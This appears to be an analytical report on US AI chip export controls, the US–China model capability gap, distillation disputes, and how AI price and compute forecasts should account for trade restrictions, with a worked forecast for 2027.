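No capability index covers the years before the controls well enough for a clean before-and-after comparison. Epoch's Chinese comparison begins in 2023, a few months after the first rules. Since then, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has risen and fallen, mainly with release dates. Alibaba's Qwen3 model reached 145.3 on the ECI in July 2025, about 2 points below the best American score. No later Chinese model in Epoch's 2025 data did noticeably better, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November, widening the gap to nearly 9 points. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 then narrowed it to about 4.5.

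None of these swings lines up with a change in the rules. The tightening of October 2023 came too early to explain them, and the United States never enforced its diffusion rule of January 2025. It approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, but few of those chips had arrived. The British figures suggest that the lag shortened between 2025 and 2026, even though the United States had added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

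The controls may have kept Chinese developers from catching up completely, even though the lag is short. But if Chinese developers would at best have tied with the Americans under free trade, the controls can't have delayed them by more than the whole lag, which averages seven months. Some of that lag would surely have existed anyway.

The steady lag could have causes other than weak controls. Following is easier than leading because the leader shows which approaches work. Chinese companies also kept getting restricted chips through smuggling and rental. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3 shows what a Chinese developer could do with access to such chips.

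### What the controls leave open

Chip controls don't stop ideas from spreading through published research, open-weight models and engineers who change employers. But American law does punish the theft of trade secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

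The most disputed channel is distillation from a competitor's model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Just Security recounts what American companies disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

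Distillation is cheap compared with the research it replaces. If the 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each and the price was $15 per million output tokens, they cost about $480,000. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for the model that first made it famous, and American agencies say distillation helped it understate that figure.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop), and said distillation had narrowed the gap with American models and cut computing costs (ExecutiveGov). *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

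The accounts and exchanges are good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but they don't show how much of the Chinese progress it explains, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak results on hacking fit the accusations, presumably because a copied model does best on the kinds of question its developer asked the original. But a model could show the same pattern if its developer had trained it towards popular tests or had fewer chips. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it can shorten a lag but is unlikely to put the follower in front.

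OpenAI and Anthropic responded by tightening their limits on training outside models with their outputs, but did not ban the practice altogether, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (November 2026). Companies can enforce their terms of service only against users they catch, and the fraudulent accounts suggest that enforcement is hard.

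### What the controls narrow

Chip controls affect large training runs, experiments and services for users. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about half the computing power that Chinese developers can probably use worldwide.

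The effect on capabilities has been smaller than these numbers suggest. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025, with a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the ECI, and GPT-4 scored 126. The American company xAI used about 120 times as much computing as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored only 147. The estimate of Grok 4's computing is speculative, and Moonshot's total leaves out any computing that American companies used to train models whose outputs Moonshot may have used. Still, as far as the tests can show, better methods made up for most of a very large difference in computing.

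Experiments are harder to observe. Rhodium Group notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly called limited computing a core constraint on competing at the frontier. They have a motive to say this because it excuses weaker models, but investment figures support the claim. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts.

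The chip shortage is clearest in serving users, as DeepSeek's peak-hour surcharges showed. It mainly limits services that run on chips under Chinese control. Hosts elsewhere run the open-weight models on American hardware, so the controls slow the use of Chinese AI inside China much more than its spread abroad.

### Chinese models abroad

The available data suggest fast growth from a small base. CAISI wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model many times to test it, or download it once and serve thousands of people.

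Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, has better evidence on why customers switch. Its co-founder told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American models. If every task cost the same, a business that moved those 75% to Chinese models would cut its bill by 60%. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the tasks left for American models are the most complex and probably the most expensive.

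Moonshot's licence for the open weights of Kimi K3 allows free internal use, but larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement, according to TechInformed. This lets Moonshot earn money from customers it lacks the chips to serve itself.

### Slow squeeze or faster substitution

McGuire makes the main case that the controls work slowly, by limiting the quantity of chips available to China. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expect, its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 to 2% in 2027. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. He argues that the lag has stayed short because Chinese developers relied on rented, smuggled and older chips, and that it will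 lengthen as those run out and frontier training runs keep growing.

Limiting how many copies of a model a company can run could also limit how capable its later models are. Rhodium Group observes that frontier companies have begun using their own models to speed up the development of the next ones. A company that can run ten times as many copies of its best model could therefore do more research than a competitor with an equally good model.

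The first signs of such a delay appeared in November 2026. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but now aims for the end of the year and may slip into 2027. If Moonshot loses all access to foreign computing, the interval between its flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also delayed its next model.

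Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. The average lag is roughly the lag at release plus half the interval. A developer that is five months behind at release is eight months behind on average if it releases every six months, and eleven months behind if it releases every twelve. Staggered releases by several developers reduce this effect. If no Chinese model has surpassed Kimi K3 since July, the Chinese lag on the ECI had already grown to nine or ten months by early December.

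The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed insiders, and both companies would benefit if Washington concluded that the rule was too harsh or if investors blamed the rule for a late product. The new limits on training on the outputs of American models came in the same month, so any delay will have at least two possible causes.

The opposing case is that controls mainly speed up substitution. They give Chinese chipmakers a captive home market, and Rhodium Group argues that they also pushed China to deploy AI rapidly, an area where it can compete without having the most chips. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its earlier pace in 2028, so it apparently sees the chip shortage as temporary.

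Both effects are probably real, but they work at different speeds. Chinese models can replace American ones abroad within months, because hosting companies there already have the chips. Replacing Nvidia inside China will take years, because SMIC still lacks the machines it needs. The quantity argument is therefore stronger for Chinese AI over the next two or three years, while the substitution argument already describes the market outside China fairly well.

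## How should an AI forecast allow for trade restrictions?

Trade restrictions have rarely changed how fast a technology gets cheaper, so an AI forecast should start from the long-run trend and adjust it for restrictions. The forecaster first has to decide which quantity to predict, because the adjustment is close to zero for the lowest price worldwide but large for the amount of computing in China.

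### Which quantity to forecast

The best world price is the lowest price anyone charges, anywhere, for a given level of ability. Chip controls hardly affect it, because any company with good chips can host an open-weight model. A forecast has to hold the level of ability fixed, because the price of a company's flagship model has no steady trend to extend. Du finds that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models, so flagship prices jump when companies release reasoning models.

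The unit matters just as much for hardware. In 37 years of data from Lafond and colleagues, the price of DRAM memory fell by 38% with each doubling of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow found a fall of only about 20% per doubling within single generations of chips. The larger figure probably reflects the price per bit, which also falls whenever a new generation stores more on each chip.

The price in one country depends on what computing costs there. Prices for smuggled hardware give a rough measure for China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for Nvidia B300 hardware in early November. Two weeks later, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) gave a price of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in Shenzhen. If both prices are for the usual eight-chip server,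 they work out to $10–12 per chip-hour over four years of constant use, before electricity. Elsewhere the same chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, which would make smuggled computing about 1.4 to 1.7 times as expensive.

Controls most directly affect the amount of computing available. Rhodium Group puts the American total at about six times what Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad. IFP reaches a similar result with a cruder count, estimating that about 75% of the world's AI computing is in the United States. That would be some 15 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 3.3 million for China.

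Capability lag depends less closely on computing power, because developers also learn from published research and from other companies' models. Rhodium Group describes a disagreement over whether AI systems that build their successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage. If they did, a computing gap that has set China back by months so far could set it back much further.

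### Trend, effect, leakage and policy

The trend needs an error range that widens with time, and computing hardware prices vary more randomly from year to year than solar panel prices. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the random part of a typical year's price change was 38 log points for DRAM and 14.5 for solar panels.

The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with 30% over the long run. But computing power per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 49% a year, three years without better chips would set a country back by about nine months instead of six.

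The next step is to decide which effects a restriction can have. Past cases suggest these starting values:

- An ordinary tariff opens a regional price gap of 10–25%, which lasts as long as the tariff does.
- Moving production shifts its cost once, by about an eighth for solar panels. Cutting chipmakers off from foreign experience might raise their costs by a third.
- Lost sales raise world costs by a few per cent at most, unless the restriction removes most of the market.
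- A change in the learning rate needs a specific cause, such as a missing tool that forces factories onto a harder process.
- A ban or export control also limits quantity, so the buyer may be unable to get the product at any legal price.

Without a specific cause for a bend in the cost curve, the forecast should keep the old learning rate. Price data can't confirm that choice, because a moderate bend could go undetected for decades.

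Leakage is restricted trade that continues by another route. Smuggled and rented chips supply about half of the computing Chinese developers use, so a forecast that assumed full enforcement would have underestimated their computing by about half. Leakage tends to grow as firms find new routes, and then governments or suppliers close some of them. Nvidia reportedly set a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas cloud partners before the remote-access rule came out. Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List.

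Policy is better handled with scenarios than with a trend. They should cover both governments, since Beijing can block chips that Washington has approved.

### What the earlier cases can lend to AI

The table compares the restrictions on solar panels, batteries and telecom equipment with two on chips.

| Case | Regional price gap | Effect on world cost | Leakage | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
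| Solar: American tariffs, 2012–2020 | 10–25% | Probably under 2% | Factories moved to Southeast Asia | Good on American prices, weak on world progress |
| Batteries: tariffs and content rules, 2022–2026 | North America 65% above China, partly from chemistry | No sign of slower learning | Exports went to Europe; foreign firms built local plants | Good on learning, thin on tariffs |
| Telecom: bans on Huawei, 2018–2026 | Unknown; forecasts of 19–30% | None visible | Long deadlines; 30% of EU networks still Chinese | Poor, because prices are secret |
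| Memory chips: price floors, 1986–1991 | American price almost doubled, briefly | World price up about 60% by 1988, partly from demand; learning rate about the same | Smuggling; South Korean producers | Good on learning, mixed on causes |
| AI chips and chipmaking tools: export controls, 2019–2026 | Computing 1.4–1.7 times dearer on smuggled chips in China | Probably small | About half of Chinese computing smuggled or rented | Second-hand and often proprietary |

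Import restrictions on solar panels and batteries raised prices for buyers in the restricting country, while foreign producers went on selling and learning elsewhere. Export controls limit foreign buyers' access to an input, so those buyers bear most of the cost and may not get the input at all.

Solar resembled AI mainly in that firms used third countries to avoid the rules, at least until November's remote-access rule. Restrictions gave Chinese makers of both batteries and AI chips a protected home market, but the battery makers CATL and BYD, unlike Huawei's chip supplier SMIC, could buy the world's best machines.

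Huawei's loss of chips is a close parallel for AI, while the bans on its network equipment are of little use for forecasting it. Huawei's worldwide phone sales fell by only about a fifth in 2020 and then collapsed in 2021, about two years after the first restrictions. Its network business kept its lead, probably with the help of stockpiles. Chinese AI developers have also had older, smuggled and rented chips to fall back on, so a steady capability lag through mid-2026 is weak evidence that the controls will never lengthen it.

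The memory price floors are the best precedent for a worldwide price rise. In 1987 a few Japanese firms dominated DRAM production and had held back output just before demand surged. Production of high-bandwidth memory is even more concentrated today. According to IFP, SK Hynix and Micron make close to 80% of it, all three major suppliers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and SK Hynix's and Micron's new factories won't reach mass production until at least 2027.

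The 1986 agreement raised costs for American computer makers, who campaigned against it. The AI controls instead leave more chips for American buyers, so their main commercial opponents are the chip sellers.

AI prices fall faster than prices did in any of the older cases. A 25% price gap puts a solar buyer nearly two years behind at the historical rate of progress. If the price of AI at a fixed capability falls 4.6-fold each year, the same gap puts an AI buyer less than two months behind.

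### How earlier forecasts about the controls did

Forecasts about chip controls were more accurate on hardware than on AI ability, and least accurate when they assumed policy would not change. The easiest to check date from 2025. In July, the American think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that "the AI capability gap between the United States and China should widen" if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. In December, McGuire made several forecasts and collected other people's estimates of Chinese chip output. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reviews a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard.

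| Forecast | Situation in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025 (US Commerce Department, quoted by McGuire) | No public count, and some of Huawei's chips used dies from TSMC | Unsettled |
| The capability gap widens (CNAS) | No clear change until July 2026, probably wider since | Wrong for a year, perhaps right later |
| Nvidia's best chip goes from 5 to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 (McGuire) | 5 to 8 times (Hudson Institute) | On course |
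| Huawei has no chip stronger than the H200 until the end of 2027 (McGuire) | Huawei now aims for early 2027 | Open, possibly three quarters too late |
| China refuses Nvidia's weaker chips as a bargaining tactic (McGuire) | It has let in only about 40,000 of the stronger H200s | Probably wrong |
| A Chinese lab overtakes on a major leaderboard (State of AI) | Chinese models in the top five, none established in first place | Not yet |

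Hardware is easier to forecast because companies publish their plans years ahead and factories take years to build. However, the 5-to-8-fold figure only partly supports McGuire, since it probably comes from the same company plans.

Estimating a model's ability from its computing is harder. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a frontier model could need millions by 2030. That growth looks plausible, since the largest data centre already holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-4 with an estimated fifth of its computing. A follower needs less computing than the leader used to reach the same ability, so forecasters can't convert a ratio of computing directly into a gap in ability.

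Policy caused the largest forecast errors. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) interpreted the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as an attempt to concentrate the computing for large training runs in the United States and trusted partner countries. The US government never enforced the rule, so any forecast that relied on it would have been wrong.

The H200 is a similar case. IFP calculated in March 2026 that the new licensing rule could allow exports of 787,000 to one million chips, and Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. IFP's figure was an upper limit, and using it as a prediction would have given a number 20 to 25 times too high. Likewise, an October 2026 forecast was that Chinese companies would be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but the remote-access rule undermined it the next month.

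### How current AI forecasts treat the controls

Most AI trend forecasts leave the controls out. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a single worldwide rate for each trend, such as fivefold yearly growth in the computing used to train frontier models. Estimates of inference prices likewise fit one rate to the lowest price any provider charges. These rates include any effect the controls have had on the world as a whole, but they apply to buyers who can use any provider.

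Chinese developers made their past progress partly on smuggled and rented chips, so a forecaster who extends that progress is implicitly assuming that the same leakage will continue.

Rhodium Group's scenarios are an exception. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud firms. The computing gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls to 3-fold or 5-fold by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. In the second, Washington enforces the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap reaches 12-fold in 2027, then either grows to 17-fold or shrinks to 5-fold by 2030.

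American policy therefore matters most over the next year or so, and Chinese chip production matters more by 2030. The published summary covers only computing, so a price forecast needs further assumptions.

### A worked forecast for December 2027

Suppose the cheapest American provider charges $100 in December 2026 for a set of tasks that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, can already do. American and Chinese developers already have models this good, so the capability lag doesn't affect the forecast.

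The safest trend comes from open-weight models, whose price for a fixed score on science questions fell 4.6-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 9.6. That takes $100 down to $22. The interval reflects uncertainty about the trend but leaves out the random shock of the coming year. In the absence of a published figure for inference, the forecast borrows DRAM's 0.38:

total uncertainty = √(0.45² + 0.38²) = 0.59 in natural logarithms

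An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side, which here means dividing or multiplying by 2.1. The American price is therefore $22, with a range of $10 to $46.

The forecast can use the same figure for every policy scenario. Even the largest H200 exports the January rule might allow would raise the price of American computing by only about 13%. B300 rents fell 7% in the weeks around the November rule, as Asian data centres looked for American customers. Both effects are small compared with the range.

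For China, the forecast uses

Chinese price = American price × starting gap × (computing gap in 2027 ÷ computing gap now)^(1/ε) × software delay

where ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their use of computing when its price rises by 1%. The assumptions are:

- The starting gap is 1.5, with a range of 1.1 to 2.2. DeepSeek charges 1.1 times the cheapest foreign host's price for output from V4.1-Flash off-peak and 2.2 times at peak hours. The estimate from smuggled servers falls in the same range.
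- The computing gap is 6 now. In 2027 it is 12 under tight enforcement and 7 under relaxation, as in Rhodium Group's scenarios. Present enforcement gets 9, a point between the two.
- ε is 1, with a range of 0.5 to 1.8. No good estimate exists for AI computing, and this assumption matters most under tight enforcement.
- Software improves equally fast in both countries, except under tight enforcement, where China's yearly gain is 3.5-fold instead of 4.1-fold. This makes its price 1.17 times higher.

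The computing gap already reflects the better chips that China doesn't get, so a separate hardware penalty would count them twice. The table gives 80% ranges, which assume that the uncertainties are independent.

| Scenario | American price | Chinese price | Chinese price ÷ American price | Chinese delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight enforcement | $22 ($10–46) | $76 ($29–200) | 3.5 (1.9–6.5) | 10 months |
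| Present enforcement | $22 ($10–46) | $49 ($20–118) | 2.3 (1.4–3.5) | 6 months |
| Relaxation | $22 ($10–46) | $38 ($16–88) | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) | 4 months |

The tasks cost about $150 in China at the start, and in the central forecast that price falls under all three policies, to about half under tight enforcement and a quarter under relaxation. The price rises only at the top of the tight-enforcement range. Most of the uncertainty in the dollar figures comes from the trend, which both countries share, so the ratio between their prices is more reliable than either price.

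The scenarios differ more in quantity. If American computing doubled in 2027, a gap of 12 would mean that Chinese computing did not grow. A gap of 9 would mean it grew by a third, and a gap of 7 would mean it grew by about 70%.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios may be most likely. Weighting present enforcement at 55%, tight enforcement at 25% and relaxation at 20% would put the Chinese price at about 2.4 times the American one. Those weights are a judgement, and the Commerce Department's decisions on data-centre licences in early 2027 could change them.

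### What should change the forecast

Rental prices will probably move first. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and then $7.19 in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, but Stan cites a report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. If the rent returned to $4.55 and providers passed on the whole saving, the American forecast would fall from $22 to about $14. In China, a falling price for smuggled servers would suggest that leakage is growing again, unless demand had fallen too.

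The number of H200s that reach China matters more than the number of licences, because Beijing has blocked chips that Washington approved. A million H200s would add about 30% to the computing Chinese firms can use and, if ε is 1, lower the price of computing in China by about a quarter. Licences for foreign data centres could matter as much, since Chinese companies probably rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad.

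Output of high-bandwidth memory is the best sign of what Huawei can produce in the near term. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, because it lacked memory. At two dies per chip, those dies would be enough for up to 750,000 chips. A reliable Chinese supplier of this memory could therefore have more than doubled Huawei's output without any improvement in chip factories.

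Yields matter less in 2027, because even doubling Huawei's estimated 2026 output would add about 12% to Chinese computing and lower the price by roughly a tenth. They matter more in the long run, because if yields on the Ascend 950 stayed below 50% for two years, that would be the best evidence yet of a worse learning rate.

Estimates of the capability lag need the most care. In September, Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described a shrinking gap. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both can be accurate, because the lag grows until a Chinese developer releases a better model.

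A longer lag also wouldn't show that chips were the cause. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of American safeguards against copying by distillation. That month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the forecast should give less weight to computing power. If Z.ai and Moonshot still can't finish their larger models by late 2027, the allowance for slower Chinese software progress should rise in every scenario.
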